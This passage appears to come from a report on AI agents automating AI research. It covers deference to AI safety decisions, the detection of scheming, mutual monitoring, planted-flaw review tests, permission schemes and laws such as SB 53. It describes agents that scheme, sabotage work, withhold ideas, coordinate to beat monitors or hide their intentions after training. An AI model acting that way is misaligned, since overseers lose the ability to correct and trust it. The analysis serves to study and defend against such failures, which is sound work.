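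Faster progress also leaves people less time to study one model before they must apply the lessons to the next. Lermen expects automation to speed up capability research more than alignment research, because capabilities are easier to score. If he is right, models could become too capable for the available tests to assess, and k would rise from one generation to the next.

### Why narrow tasks are only partial protection

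Giving each agent a narrow task makes some of these failures less likely. An agent that only filters training data can't rewrite the tests, and one with no internet access has fewer ways to start a rogue deployment. Narrow tasks also limit how much damage a single mistake can do.

Many narrow tasks can together determine what a successor model is like. One agent might choose training examples, another grade the answers and a third write the tests, without any of them seeing the whole project. If all three are copies of the same model, they could push the successor in the same direction without communicating. Suppose a hundred tasks each change some tendency of the successor by 1%. If the changes go in random directions, they mostly cancel out and typically leave a net change of about 10%. If they all increase the tendency, it ends up about 2.7 times as strong.

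Tasks that look technical also involve judgment. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that tests a model for bad behavior. The agent has to decide which behaviors to look for, what situations to create and how to interpret the results. A reviewer could find each decision reasonable and still miss that the tests together omit something important. Bowkis and colleagues also expect measures of success to contain more hidden flaws if agents design them.

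A company could protect itself better by using models of different origins for training and testing, and by keeping some tests inaccessible to the agents. It would also need to examine the combined effect of the work, since reviewing each piece separately can't reveal a bias that only appears when the pieces are taken together.

### Losing influence without a misaligned agent

People could also lose control even if no single agent is misaligned or makes a serious mistake. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that the economy, culture and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. Consumer spending accounts for around 70% of US economic output, and payments for labor equal about 60% of it. A government that relies on its citizens' work and taxes has a reason to care what they want.

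As AI systems replace people, this dependence weakens. People may account for a smaller share of income and spending, which gives them less influence over what companies produce. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens. Companies can use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the change harder to resist. People as a whole might lose the ability to direct the economy even if each AI system does exactly what its owner asks. They might still be prosperous, or, in the extreme case, be unable to afford necessities because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials.

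Kulveit and colleagues say similar arguments could apply to research. An AI company currently needs its researchers to be willing to work, so they can influence it by objecting, refusing a project or resigning. If agents did nearly all the research, the company could ignore those objections with little consequence. Companies would also have less reason to train new researchers, so fewer people would be able to judge the agents' work later. This could all happen without anyone deciding to exclude people from AI research.

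The argument is less certain for society as a whole than for a single company. People who don't work still vote, own property and go to court, and they might use obedient AI systems to protect those rights. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because the same competitive pressures would affect the institutions people rely on. They also say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the outcome. But laws and constitutions usually change slowly, which gives people some time to respond, whereas a company can replace much of its research staff without changing any law.

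### Learning while the stakes are low

Gradual delegation can also make AI research safer. If a company starts by giving agents small, reversible tasks, people can find and fix faults before the agents do more important work, and can learn which tests work and where agents tend to fail. A company that kept agents away from research until they were extremely capable would have to learn all of this when mistakes could do far more damage. The repairs after the 2026 incidents are examples of this learning, though some of the incidents harmed outsiders.

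Science has long corrected itself in a similar way. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light traveled through an invisible substance called the aether, and the idea was abandoned after experiments and a better theory contradicted it. Bowkis and colleagues accept that repeated testing corrects errors in many fields, but they worry that the evidence against a mistaken safety assessment might come only after a company has deployed a dangerous model.

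Gradual delegation therefore works best for faults that show up early and cause limited harm, and less well for faults that appear only in more capable models or longer tasks. Current models often reveal bad intentions in their written reasoning, so a company could become good at catching those and still be unprepared for a model that doesn't reveal them. A scheming agent could also behave well on small tasks because it expects to get larger ones.

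The company also has to be able to act on what it learns. Today it can usually go back to an earlier model, retrain the current one or pause, but Lermen warns that a misaligned system far more capable than people might prevent all three. Even without such resistance, fast research can make repairs difficult. If a fault takes six months to discover and each generation takes a year to build, the company may have only one model to repair. With two-week generations, thirteen more models may have built on the fault by then. To recover, the company would need a sound model from before the fault and enough people who still know how to do the research.

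## When researchers would let AI systems take over safety decisions

Some AI safety researchers expect that people will eventually be unable to supervise AI research usefully, and they are planning for it. If a company's agents finish 10,000 tasks a day that would each take a person four hours, they do the work of 5,000 people on eight-hour days. A researcher who clicks "approve" on the results can't know whether the agents have weakened the company's security or faked a safety test. The company is then practicing deference, which means relying on AI systems for nearly all the work and judgment in an area without being able to check them fully.

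Other researchers would refuse to defer to AI systems, or would rather delay when anyone has to. Much of the disagreement is about whether people can test an AI system's trustworthiness, whether a trustworthy system would build trustworthy successors, and whether waiting is possible.

### Three strategies for a handoff

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in almost every field. One plan for making it safe, which its proponents call "passing the buck", is for people to build a system somewhat better than they are at safety research, check that they can trust it, and leave the rest of the work to it. Such a system would be easier to test than a superintelligence. It would also work quickly, since six months of research at ten times human speed amounts to five years at human speed.

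The proponents describe three strategies, which differ in what the company asks of this system. In a single handoff, the system does all the remaining work. In a repeated handoff, it only has to build a more capable successor that can take over from it. In the adviser strategy, the company asks the system whether it should be trusted with either job.

| Strategy | What the AI system does | What the developer needs to know | Main difficulty |
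|---|---|---|---|
| Single handoff | All the remaining work on safe superintelligence | It can do every part of the job and will stay safe throughout | Nobody can test it on a job of that size beforehand |
| Repeated handoff | Builds a more capable successor, which does the same | It can recognize a successor that only pretends to be safe | All the systems may share a blind spot |
| Adviser | Judges whether the company should trust it | Its research is sound and its advice honest | People may not know what it has failed to consider |

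The proponents would combine the strategies. An honest adviser with excellent judgment could still overlook something, and researchers who had never thought about the later steps wouldn't notice. The researchers would need a fair idea of the whole job before they could use the advice.

### Safer than the people it replaces

Under this plan, a handoff only has to be safer than continued human supervision, not absolutely safe. Human supervisors can leak secrets, tamper with training data, make mistakes and stop paying attention to alarms. To make the comparison manageable, the proponents imagine an AI agent taking each person's place. The handoff improves safety if the agents are more trustworthy than the people they replace and more capable at everything that matters for the job.

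A company could assess AI agents' capability much as it assesses job applicants. Its experts would discuss difficult problems with the agents and try them out on real work. To test them on longer projects, the company could remove two years of AI research from a model's training data and see whether the agents rediscovered the results faster than people originally did. Each of these tests would be expensive, so the company could run only a few.

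Copies of one model are more likely than individual employees to share blind spots. The proponents therefore require that the agents' faults be no more alike than an agent's faults and a person's. A company that runs thousands of copies of its best model would find this condition hard to meet.

### Whether anyone can test for trust

In this plan, an agent is trustworthy if it is about as safe in its real job as it appeared in tests. The most direct argument for trusting an agent is that if it behaves well on tasks similar to its real job, and isn't faking, it will probably keep behaving well. But the real job may involve decades of work, and no practical test resembles that.

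The proponents would extend their trust in AI agents in small steps. Agents that people trust with three months of work could test agents doing six months of work, which could test agents doing a year of work, and so on. Seven doublings turn three months into 32 years. Since each step changes the job only a little, a sudden change in behavior would most likely mean that the agents had been faking their earlier behavior.

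If failures at each step were independent and nobody corrected them, each step would need a 99.3% chance of success for there to be a 95% chance that all seven succeed. The proponents hope that agents would correct small errors along the way. They compare alignment to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back after a nudge unless the nudge is hard enough to send it over the rim. They don't know whether AI systems behave this way, but they argue that agents could investigate the question at least as well as people could.

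Critics object that the process starts with human judgment, which may itself be flawed. If people can't tell good alignment research from bad, an AI system trained on their approval may learn to exploit their mistakes. Proponents answer that they would train agents to imitate how sensible people change their minds in response to evidence, so the agents could eventually reach better conclusions than their trainers. Critics also doubt that several agents with three months each can judge what one agent would do with six months, because some thinking must be done in sequence.

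It is harder to decide what to do when a test catches an agent scheming. Training the agent to pass the test may only teach it to hide its intentions better. The company could instead keep the test out of training and use it only to choose between models it has trained in different ways. Suppose half of these models are schemers, and the test catches 90% of schemers and never flags an honest model. About 9% of the models that pass would then be schemers, compared with 50% if training had taught every schemer to pass. The test becomes less reliable each time the company uses it to choose a model, but more slowly than if the company used it in training.

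Even perfect detection of scheming wouldn't be enough to justify handing over safety decisions, because good behavior on familiar tasks doesn't guarantee good judgment on new ones. A musician whose kindness and honesty are real could still do terrible damage if they ran a country's economy.

Some of the proposed safeguards don't depend on the agents' good intentions. A company could have agents watch one another, and test the watchers with fake attacks that look just like real ones. In one design, the system would fail silently only if four models all stopped cooperating at about the same time. The proponents compare the agents to the subjects of a hated dictator. Nicolae Ceaușescu ruled Romania for most of the 1980s, although even senior officials and much of the army disliked him, because his opponents found it hard to act together. Copies of a model might coordinate much more easily, since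 each can predict what the others will do. The company could also reward agents for exposing misbehavior, provided the agents wanted different things and believed they would receive the rewards. The proponents regard monitoring and rewards as additional layers of defense, and would much rather rely on alignment.

Another safeguard, best suited to the adviser strategy, is to have agents spend the equivalent of several human years researching whether a handoff is safe, under human supervision and with every action recorded. Human reviewers would then read parts of the record, raise objections and check whether the agents had already dealt with them. Another team would plant sabotage in the record to see whether the reviewers found it. The company would have a reason to accept the agents' answer if more human research seemed unlikely to change it. This works only if people can judge the research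 piece by piece. Even then, a mistaken assumption that runs through all of it could survive many checks.

### Which safety research people can check

How far people can check AI safety research depends on the kind of research. In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, part of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the easiest kind of work to check "number-go-up", where someone only has to see whether a score improved. Much of the research that makes models more capable is like this.

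Normal science, such as biology, physics or mathematics, comes next. Reviewers ask whether a hypothesis fits the data, whether it makes new predictions they can test, and whether a proof is correct. They make mistakes, but people have a good record of settling such questions. The hardest kind is conceptual research, where people can't do most of the checking with experiments or proofs and have to rely on thinking it through. Carlsmith's examples are philosophy, predicting the distant future and some political debates, where progress has been much less clear.

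A lot of alignment research is normal science. For example, an agent might propose a way to detect dishonest answers, and reviewers could test it on models trained to lie. Carlsmith would delegate this kind of work first. The agents could then do a lot of research on evaluation, including how well good behavior carries over from tasks people can check to tasks they can't. This would put people in a better position to delegate the conceptual research later.

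Reviewers can also examine the process behind the research, for instance by studying how the AI system that produced it behaves elsewhere. Carlsmith thinks this could be very powerful if the system isn't scheming. He is less sure how far AI help can improve people's ability to judge the work directly. For example, he doubts it would let the average person who does small paid tasks online evaluate new string theory research.

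Carlsmith's goal is what Jan Leike calls an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that can safely do all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. A company that had one wouldn't need to hand over control. People could evaluate the work as the AI produced it and intervene only when they found a problem, so they wouldn't necessarily slow it down.

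Scheming would make all of this harder. Besides sabotaging their work, the agents might withhold good ideas. A reviewer who can recognize good research still can't tell that a better result exists if the agent never produces it.

Carlsmith's order seems sensible, but the kind of judgment that worries Bowkis and colleagues comes last. Even after a thousand sound experiments on a new model, someone would have to decide whether it was safe.

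### Why the first system should be barely good enough

If a company did decide to defer to AI systems, Ryan Greenblatt would have it choose systems only slightly more capable than the job requires (*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Redwood Research, 2026). These systems would do virtually all the work of building better and safer successors, protect against outside dangers such as another developer's misaligned AI, and make the strategic decisions. People would keep control of longer-term questions about values, such as how the world should be governed.

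Greenblatt thinks the first system should probably be no smarter than the best human experts, though it might run more than 30 times as fast. He expects smarter systems to be more likely to scheme and harder to oversee and control. The first system can do more analysis than people would have had time for, then build a smarter one if it concludes that would be safe.

A smarter system would also save less time than its speed suggests. Suppose people need three months to prepare a safe handoff, and the AI system then does work that would take people a year. At 20 times human speed, the whole process takes about 3.6 months. At 500 times human speed, it takes just over three months, which is 16% less. Amdahl's law applies here too, because the human preparation takes three months however fast the AI system works.

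Greenblatt also suspects that companies will be biased toward waiting for a stronger model. Handing over decisions sounds more frightening than training the next model, so a company might delay the handoff and keep training more capable models. It could end up with systems that are harder to trust and little idea of how to trust them.

Greenblatt's advice to defer to AI systems just above the minimum capability needed for the job might be much less cautious than it sounds, because even that minimum could be dangerous. Safety research offers few examples to learn from, so the job might require a system that learns from limited experience as well as the best people do. If such a system could also train on vastly more experience than any person gets in a lifetime, it might quickly become superhuman in many fields. Greenblatt guesses that the job doesn't require learning this well from limited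 experience, but he isn't confident.

### What a system needs besides honesty

In most of his essay, Greenblatt assumes that researchers have separately ruled out scheming. He still asks a great deal of the system:

- It has to try hard on confusing, open-ended problems where people can't check the answer, such as how to manage the risks of AI in general.
- It needs good judgment where feedback is poor, which includes knowing when to stop making models more capable.
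- It has to remain "corrigible" to some group of people, meaning that it follows their orders, tells them the truth and lets them change or shut it down.
- It has to keep these qualities through the equivalent of decades of work by thousands of copies, without the copies persuading one another of something absurd.

Greenblatt's standard is the judgment of a diverse group of fairly virtuous human safety researchers. Such researchers disagree strongly about what to do, but he thinks the judgment of many thoughtful people in the field would be good enough, because agents could pursue several approaches at once and experiments would settle some disputes. Poor judgment might make the work several times slower without ruining it.

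In the online discussion of *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, a commenter points out that experts don't seem to believe in combining approaches. Acting on their own views, some help AI companies build more powerful systems and others try to stop those companies. The objection has some force, because a company can run opposing experiments in parallel but must choose whether to train the next model.

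Greenblatt suggests testing whether a system meets his standard by trying it in fields where people can check the answers, or by asking it to reproduce unpublished research. The company could also train a system with deliberately weak supervision and see how much worse it behaves. If its behavior depends heavily on the quality of supervision, it probably won't behave well on work that nobody can supervise.

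These tests can cover long stretches of work fairly quickly if the agents run much faster than people. If agents were going to work alone for five months at 50 times human speed, the company could first give them a one-month trial, which would cover about four years of human work. The agents would then have to stay reliable for only five times as long as in the trial. But people might need many months or even years to check what the agents had done. Greenblatt expects the testing to be a "huge mess" if a company has only a few months for it, and much easier with a few years.

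AI companies will solve some of these problems to make their products useful, since customers complain about agents that follow instructions badly. But customers have no reason to complain about a scheming agent, which may do excellent work to gain trust.

### The basin of good deference

The first system doesn't have to be perfect if it makes its successors better. Greenblatt hopes for what he calls a "Basin of Good Deference". A system is in the basin if it is aligned, wise and competent enough to build successors that are better in all three respects while avoiding catastrophe. Its small faults would then shrink from one generation to the next, instead of growing as they would in a misalignment cycle.

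He feels "pretty confident" that something like the basin is real, but he doesn't know how it would work or how hard it is to get into. To improve its successor's judgment, a system must already have enough judgment to recognize an improvement. If a capability is missing, people could supply it until a later system can, for example by making the strategic decisions themselves.

Staying in the basin also takes work that could have gone into making models more capable. Greenblatt expresses this as a tax, which is 100% when a company puts as much work into keeping its systems trustworthy as into improving their capabilities. He thinks the tax could be negligible, or so high that keeping systems trustworthy takes ten times as much work as improving their capabilities.

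The tax, or the extra effort needed to make AI systems trustworthy, determines how far ahead of its rivals a company needs to be. Suppose a reckless rival with the same resources skips this effort and needs T months to reach some dangerous level of capability. If progress is proportional to effort, a company with a tax of t takes (1 + t) × T months, so it needs a lead of t × T months to get there at the same time. If T is one month, a 100% tax requires a one-month lead, and a 1,000% tax requires ten months. The company's AI systems might reduce the required lead by negotiating with rivals or by sharing safety methods with them, which could make everyone safer.

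### More than 90%, if the start is good

Greenblatt estimates that AI systems would have a "pretty high chance (>90%?)" of managing the risks after a good start, with a small or moderate lead of, say, one month. He bases this estimate on judgment rather than a model or an experiment.

The chance of a good start matters at least as much as the chance of success after one. Suppose a company has a 50% chance of a good start, with a 90% chance of success after a good start and a 20% chance after a bad one. Its overall chance of success is 55%. Raising the 90% to 99% adds 4.5 percentage points, while raising the chance of a good start from 50% to 80% adds 21. An estimate of success after a good start is therefore a weak reason for a company to defer to AI systems before it knows how to achieve that start.

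Greenblatt himself warns that a rushed handoff "poses huge risks" and says buying more time would be highly preferable. He thinks a rushed handoff is probably the best option only for people who can't buy that time. On the path he expects by default, he thinks somewhat more of the danger comes from systems that lack wisdom, competence or alignment than from systems that scheme. For a careful developer with months to spare, he expects scheming to make up most of the remaining risk.

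The best date for a handoff would depend on how much humans and AI systems could each do with more time. People should delay the handoff by a month if their work in that month would make a good start much more likely, but if their work had nearly stopped helping, it would be better to let the AI systems use that time. A company would have to guess how much an extra month would help in either group's hands.

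### Trust too early, decisions too late

Companies may choose handoff dates for other reasons. The forecasters who distinguish trust handoffs from decision handoffs expect powerful people to hand over trust too early, while the risks still outweigh the benefits, and to hand over decisions too late. They imagine a period in which AI systems control their own data centers and could take over the world. People would still insist on making decisions that the systems would make better and faster, so society would have accepted the danger without getting much of the benefit.

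The early part of this prediction fits what Anthropic and OpenAI have done so far. AI systems do most of the monitoring of other AI systems, while people still choose the direction of research. This isn't strong evidence that people will hand over decisions too late, because current agents aren't yet clearly better than people at making them. The forecasters also say they aren't confident, since even a trustworthy system might make choices that people would reject.

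Researchers also describe two cases in which handing trust to AI systems early could make sense. Two countries in an arms race might distrust each other's promises but both trust an AI system they had trained to enforce an agreement. Or a government might conclude that a crisis was moving too fast for people to handle. In both cases, someone must already have found a way to tell whether an AI system will do what it promises.

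### Refusing to hand over trust

Opponents of an early handoff think this assumption is false today and that planners should say so. They argue that a company that doesn't know how to align its models should not put them in a position to do catastrophic harm, however likely it is that some company will do so. They worry that detailed plans for deference could make a reckless choice look normal.

The other side answers that a company may have to give up control even when there is a serious chance that its systems are scheming, because the alternatives could be worse. Greenblatt can imagine deferring even to systems that are probably scheming, as a last resort when almost no time is left. Some opponents accept that such a situation could arise, and disagree mainly about how readily to believe a company that says it is in one. A company under pressure from a rival has an incentive to think that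 its alternatives are worse, and it would hold most of the evidence.

People also disagree about which work AI systems should be kept out of. In *Would you agree that AI R&D and datacenter security are safety-critical domains?*, an online exchange, one participant argues that people should intervene before AI systems automate AI research, because misalignment could reach a superintelligent successor still inside the data center. The reply is that "AI R&D" and "datacenter security" are too broad to rule out. If a model looks for unusual activity on a company's network alongside the people who already do so, it makes the network safer even if it sometimes fails. This answers the objection to using AI in safety work, but it doesn't justify removing the people.

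### Whether waiting is possible

More time would help with nearly every difficulty in these plans, so how people could get it matters a lot. With about ten years, Greenblatt would slow progress throughout, spend some of that time at the highest capability level people could manage without deferring to AI systems, and leave some for the AI systems to use after people defer to them. With decades, people could avoid depending on AI judgment for much longer and try other ways to get better at alignment, such as enhancing human intelligence or running detailed copies of human brains on computers.

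Carlsmith also considers a long global pause and the copying of brains, but thinks it would be unwise to count on either. Like Lermen, he worries that capability research could speed up more than safety research. He says holding back capabilities remains extremely important because AI researchers also need time to do the safety work. Some philosophers go further and call for a permanent ban on advanced AI research. They argue that ordinary safety work may increase the danger by helping companies build the systems that pose it.

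OpenAI paused training twice in 2026, which shows that a leading company can stop while its rivals continue. But the pauses lasted less than a month in total, and Greenblatt would like a few years for testing alone. A delay that long would probably require an agreement among companies and governments, and people who doubt that such an agreement is possible have more reason to prepare to defer to AI systems.

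Preparing for deference and buying time can also support each other. AI systems that do safety research under supervision might find clear evidence that the next model is dangerous, which could persuade governments to slow down. Greenblatt expects trustworthy systems to recommend slowing down in some situations, but worries that companies won't listen. A company's leaders might prefer a 90% chance of building superintelligence themselves, with a 30% risk that AI takes over, to a 20% chance of building it with no such risk. The leaders might also train their systems not to tell them they are being reckless. Deference would then have little value, because the company would have given up its ability to check the systems while still ignoring their judgment.

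## Rules for granting, limiting and reporting AI authority

A company that isn't ready to defer to its agents can still give them more authority in small steps. It then needs rules that set what an agent has to show before it gets more authority, and when the company takes some back.

### Permissions that follow the stakes

Some tasks are much safer to delegate than others. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists the features that matter, including how much harm a failure would do, whether anyone could undo it and how easily people can verify the result. An agent that sends emails needs stricter limits than one that only drafts them. People can safely delegate a mathematical proof to an agent they don't trust because they can check the proof, but open-ended research requires a trusted agent or intensive oversight.

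A company could therefore set permissions for each kind of action. It might let an agent edit a copy of some code freely, but require a second reviewer before the agent changes the shared version and a manager's approval before it changes how the company tests its models.

The company also has to decide how many agents each person supervises. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the idea of a "span of control" from research on human organizations, where it means the number of workers one manager can handle. For AI agents, it is the number a person can watch without getting too tired or missing too many errors. That number should be lower for critical work than for routine work.

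Agents can also delegate to other agents. Tomašev and colleagues worry about long chains in which each agent accepts any request that breaks no obvious rule and passes it on, so a small misunderstanding early in the chain can cause harm further down. They want agents to question ambiguous requests or ask a person to confirm them. A company can also limit permissions along the chain, so that an agent delegating part of its task passes on only the permissions needed for that part.

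### Authority that depends on current evidence

Permissions that suit a task when it starts may no longer be justified when the agent acts. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes a system that keeps updating them. Whoever is in charge sets a limit on what the agent may ever do. Within that limit, the agent's authority depends on evidence that is still valid and applies to the current situation. A sound test of a model may reveal little about it after engineers retrain it. Authority shrinks when the evidence stops applying, and new evidence can restore it, but never beyond the limit.

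Shajari's main example is an agent that trades on financial markets. If a severe disruption hits the market, the tests that justified the agent's authority may no longer apply, even though the agent hasn't changed. The system might then lower the agent's trading limits or require human approval.

Each change in the agent's authority also gets a new version number. Suppose the agent gets approval for an order under version 41, but its authority shrinks before the order goes out. The system is now on version 42, so it rejects the order, and the agent has to request approval again.

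Shajari tested the system only in simulated trading and doesn't claim that it would prevent harm elsewhere. The system also can't enforce a requirement if nobody can reliably observe whether the agent complies. AI research has important requirements of this kind, such as not giving the next model a hidden bias.

### An agent asks for chips

Suppose a company lets an agent spend 500 chip-hours a day on experiments without asking (a chip-hour is one chip running for one hour). The ceiling is 2,000. The company chose 500 because, in a trial, the current model stayed within its budget and reported its results accurately.

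A limit on computing power alone would treat two requests for the same amount alike, even if only one of them needs a person's approval. For example, an agent requests 300 chip-hours to compare two ways of filtering data. The experiment runs in an isolated environment, engineers can stop it at any time, and nobody will use the result until a researcher has checked it, so the system approves the request automatically. Another agent with the same allowance requests 300 chip-hours to write training data for the company's next model. A flaw in this data could be hard to remove later, so a person has to decide.

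The first agent then divides its experiment among five helpers. Each helper gets 60 chip-hours, which come out of the original 300. If each inherited the full allowance of 500 instead, the five could spend 2,500 chip-hours a day, and if each started five more helpers, those 25 could spend 12,500. The system also adds up requests over time, since an agent could otherwise split one large run into many small ones.

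On Tuesday, before any chips are free, engineers upgrade the model. The trial tested the old version, so the agent's limit falls to 50 until the new version passes the same trial. Monday's experiment is still in the queue. When its turn comes, the cluster checks its approval and does not start it, because the approval is out of date.

Repeating the trial after every upgrade would take time, and a manager in a hurry might decide that the old evidence still applies. If the company let AI agents make that decision, they would be setting their own limits.

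### Four minimum safeguards

In 2024, an international group of scientists proposed that no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and help, but it wasn't clear what would count as meaningful approval. Twenty experts discussed the problem at a two-day workshop. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) sets out four safeguards that came from the workshop.

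Two of them should be in place by the time AI agents do most of a company's internal research and engineering. The test is whether the company would lose more productivity by giving up its agents than by laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. By then:

- The company's staff should thoroughly understand how its models are trained and tested and why it considers them safe. They shouldn't rely on AI systems to judge the safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust those systems.
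- The company should be able to detect agents that misuse large amounts of computing power, for example to start an unauthorized training run. It should also have a plan for restricting such agents or shutting them down.

The other two should be in place before agents can quickly bring AI systems to catastrophic capabilities, meaning the ability to kill tens of millions of people or disrupt key government institutions. "Quickly" means within about a year, with little human help and less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training. By then:

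- The company should promptly tell its home government about catastrophic risks that arise from AI-accelerated research, including risks from models it uses only internally.
- It should be able to stop well-funded attackers, insiders and its own agents from stealing its critical software.

OpenAI may be close to the point where safeguards on understanding and misuse should be in place, if its median researcher really would give up 40% of their team to keep the best coding agents. Anthropic has acknowledged that its teams may accept code they don't fully understand, which suggests that the safeguard on understanding will be hard to meet.

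The safeguards on disclosure and theft may never become necessary, since Clymer and colleagues aren't sure that software research alone can produce such rapid gains. But they say most of these practices take more than two years to prepare, so a company that began when the paper came out in April 2025 would still be preparing in late 2026. Protection against theft also matters before such gains occur. Sarma and colleagues point out that research agents have insider access to a company's most sensitive code, data and models, so an attacker who took over one agent could influence later models.

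None of this is binding. Clymer and colleagues call their thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action". A company could also wrongly believe that it understands its own research, so outsiders would need a way to test that belief.

### Planting flaws for reviewers to find

Pistillo and colleagues propose testing the review process by planting flaws, such as a code change with a backdoor, among the agents' real work. The company would then report how many flaws got past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. American airports already test baggage screeners this way, by projecting fictitious weapons onto their screens. Clinical laboratories have to process samples whose known results are withheld from them, alongside samples from real patients.

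Suppose a monitor flags 90% of the planted flaws, and people recognize 80% of the ones they see. If people saw every flagged flaw, 28% of all the planted flaws would still get through. But at Anthropic, people review only about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts, so they might never see most of the planted flaws. The company couldn't tell from a single overall figure whether people had missed the flaws or never looked at them. To find out, it would have to put some of the flaws directly in front of its reviewers.

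Estimating how many flaws reviewers miss would also require many planted flaws. If reviewers caught all of 20 planted flaws, they could still be missing up to 14% of such flaws in general (with 95% confidence). If they caught all of 300, they could be missing up to about 1%.

Even then, Pistillo and colleagues expect detection to look better in the results than it really is, because both people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test. A company could also improve its score by planting flaws that are easy to find. An outside body could prevent this by choosing the flaws and the dates, though the test would still cover only the kinds of flaw that body had thought of.

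Pistillo and colleagues also want companies to report the time from an agent's action to a flag, from the flag to a human review, and from the review to a fix. A government could treat a sudden rise in the total as a warning that reviewers can't keep up. A company could shorten these times by letting AI systems resolve the flags, so Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report those cases separately.

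### Computing power without approval

Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies report the automation level of each type of task, to measure how far agents set the direction of research. The reports would include a warning for any line of research in which AI leads every task. Companies would also report how much computing power agents can use without approval, because an agent's allowance can grow a hundredfold while its automation level stays the same. They also have to report how much groups of agents could use together, since agents with small allowances could pool them.

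A company could report that its AI agents used no computing power at their own discretion by having a manager approve their whole budget every week. A better measure would count all the computing power used for experiments that no person had approved individually.

### Decisions reserved for people

Pistillo and colleagues also want each company to list the decisions that only people may authorize. Their examples include starting large training runs, deploying models, loosening oversight, and choosing which version of a model to develop further.

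It is unclear which of these decisions companies have committed to keeping. Anthropic said in the November 2026 filing for its stock market debut, which Pistillo and colleagues quote, that it was considering requiring "human review and approval of certain decisions" as agents take on more of its research. It hasn't said which decisions.

Pistillo and colleagues suggest that the list could include decisions to shut down agents or training runs. That might make incidents last longer. It would probably be better to let monitors stop a run but require a person to restart it, because an unnecessary stop usually only delays work, while a mistaken restart could put a dangerous agent back to work. People would still have to review the stops, since a misaligned monitor could use them to block safety research.

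Reserving a decision for people achieves little if their approval becomes a formality, and the 86% result in Anthropic's trial suggests how easily that could happen. Pistillo and colleagues would test for this by planting flawed proposals and counting how many the managers override.

The company should also count how many sound proposals the manager rejects, because a manager who rejected every proposal would get a perfect score for catching flawed ones. A manager who rejects 80% of flawed proposals is exercising judgment if they reject only 10% of sound ones, but if they reject 80% of those too, they are doing no better than choosing at random.

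The test is also hard to use for rare decisions. If a committee makes ten major decisions a year and the company plants 20 flawed proposals, two thirds of the proposals it reviews will be fake. The company would have to use separate exercises instead, and the committee would know that nothing was at stake in them.

Pistillo and colleagues also want companies to describe every case in which an AI system made a decision reserved for humans, whether by accident or on purpose. An empty record would be reassuring only if the company were good at finding such cases.

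### Comparing the proposed measures

*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, an earlier paper by Chan and colleagues (March 2026), proposes 14 metrics. They cover more subjects than the proposal by Pistillo and colleagues, such as how researchers spend their time and how much of the research budget goes to computing power. The two proposals overlap on review and decisions, which are the focus of Pistillo and colleagues.

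| Subject | Pistillo and colleagues | Closest metric from Chan and colleagues | What both could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | Share of planted flaws that get past monitors and people | Share of attempts caught when an AI system is told to subvert research in a test environment | Methods the testers didn't think of |
| Ordinary mistakes | No separate measure | Share of sampled AI work with defects, and how long the defects took to find | Defects that nobody ever finds |
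| Computing power | Amount agents can spend on experiments without approval | How all computing power is divided among training, experiments, internal agents and other uses | Whether the experiments were worthwhile |
| Decisions | Decisions reserved for people, and share of flawed proposals they override | Actions AI may take and the approval each needs, plus surveys about AI's role in major decisions | AI influence on which options people consider |
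| Breaches | Cases where AI made a reserved decision | Number and severity of real attempts to subvert research | Attempts that agents hide successfully |

The search for ordinary mistakes fills a gap in Apollo's proposal. A company would take a random sample of agents' work, such as code changes and analyses of experiments, and record the defects found and the kind of human review that had missed them. This could reveal honest errors that nobody would think to plant. The method works better for code than for research papers, where experts may disagree about what counts as a defect and may not notice one until years later.

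Apollo's planted proposals test whether people properly review what they approve, which a list of permissions can't show. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the human approvals on such a list "could be perfunctory", and that staff might understate AI's role in major decisions to protect their reputations.

Chan and colleagues also warn that most of their metrics measure automation that has already happened. If one human task is holding up research that is otherwise automated, handing that task to AI could greatly speed up progress while barely changing these metrics. This is a good reason to report important decisions individually.

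Companies would collect most of these figures themselves. Chan and colleagues note that a company might understate its automation to avoid government intervention or exaggerate it to attract investors. Outside checks would help only if companies can't narrow them. Pistillo and colleagues report that METR's assessment of Anthropic was originally going to include verifying how much computing power the company devotes to safety, but that this check was dropped partway through.

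### What existing laws cover

California has the clearest rules about AI that companies use internally. Its law SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes these as risks of 50 or more deaths, chemical or biological weapons, or more than $1 billion in theft or damage. Chan and colleagues point out that the plans must cover the internal use of frontier models, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight.

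The law also covers companies' assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, which they give to the state. The California Legislature exempted these assessments from public-records requests, so officials can learn things from them that the public can't. According to a summary from the Governor of California (2025), the law also protects whistleblowers, lets the attorney general seek civil penalties, and has a state department recommend updates every year.

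Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to a committee analysis for the California Assembly. But CalMatters reports that the term covers only events such as deaths, injuries or an actual catastrophe, so a company might not have to report a break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

SB 53 therefore covers activity inside the company, but it mainly addresses catastrophic risk. A developer could comply without revealing how much computing power its AI agents control or which decisions it reserves for people.

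Illinois and New York have similar laws, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI have committed to sharing safety reports on their models with the EU's AI Office. The duties behind the code generally begin when a company puts a model on the European market, so a model used only for internal research could fall outside them. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that companies could use the American and European reports to describe handoff, but conclude that existing rules largely don't require this.

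California has also begun to set rules for organizations that check AI companies. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records that a law on "independent verification organizations" passed on September 9, 2026. An analysis for the California Assembly describes these organizations as super-auditors that can judge whether a model exceeds the minimum legal requirements.

### Caps and shutdown orders

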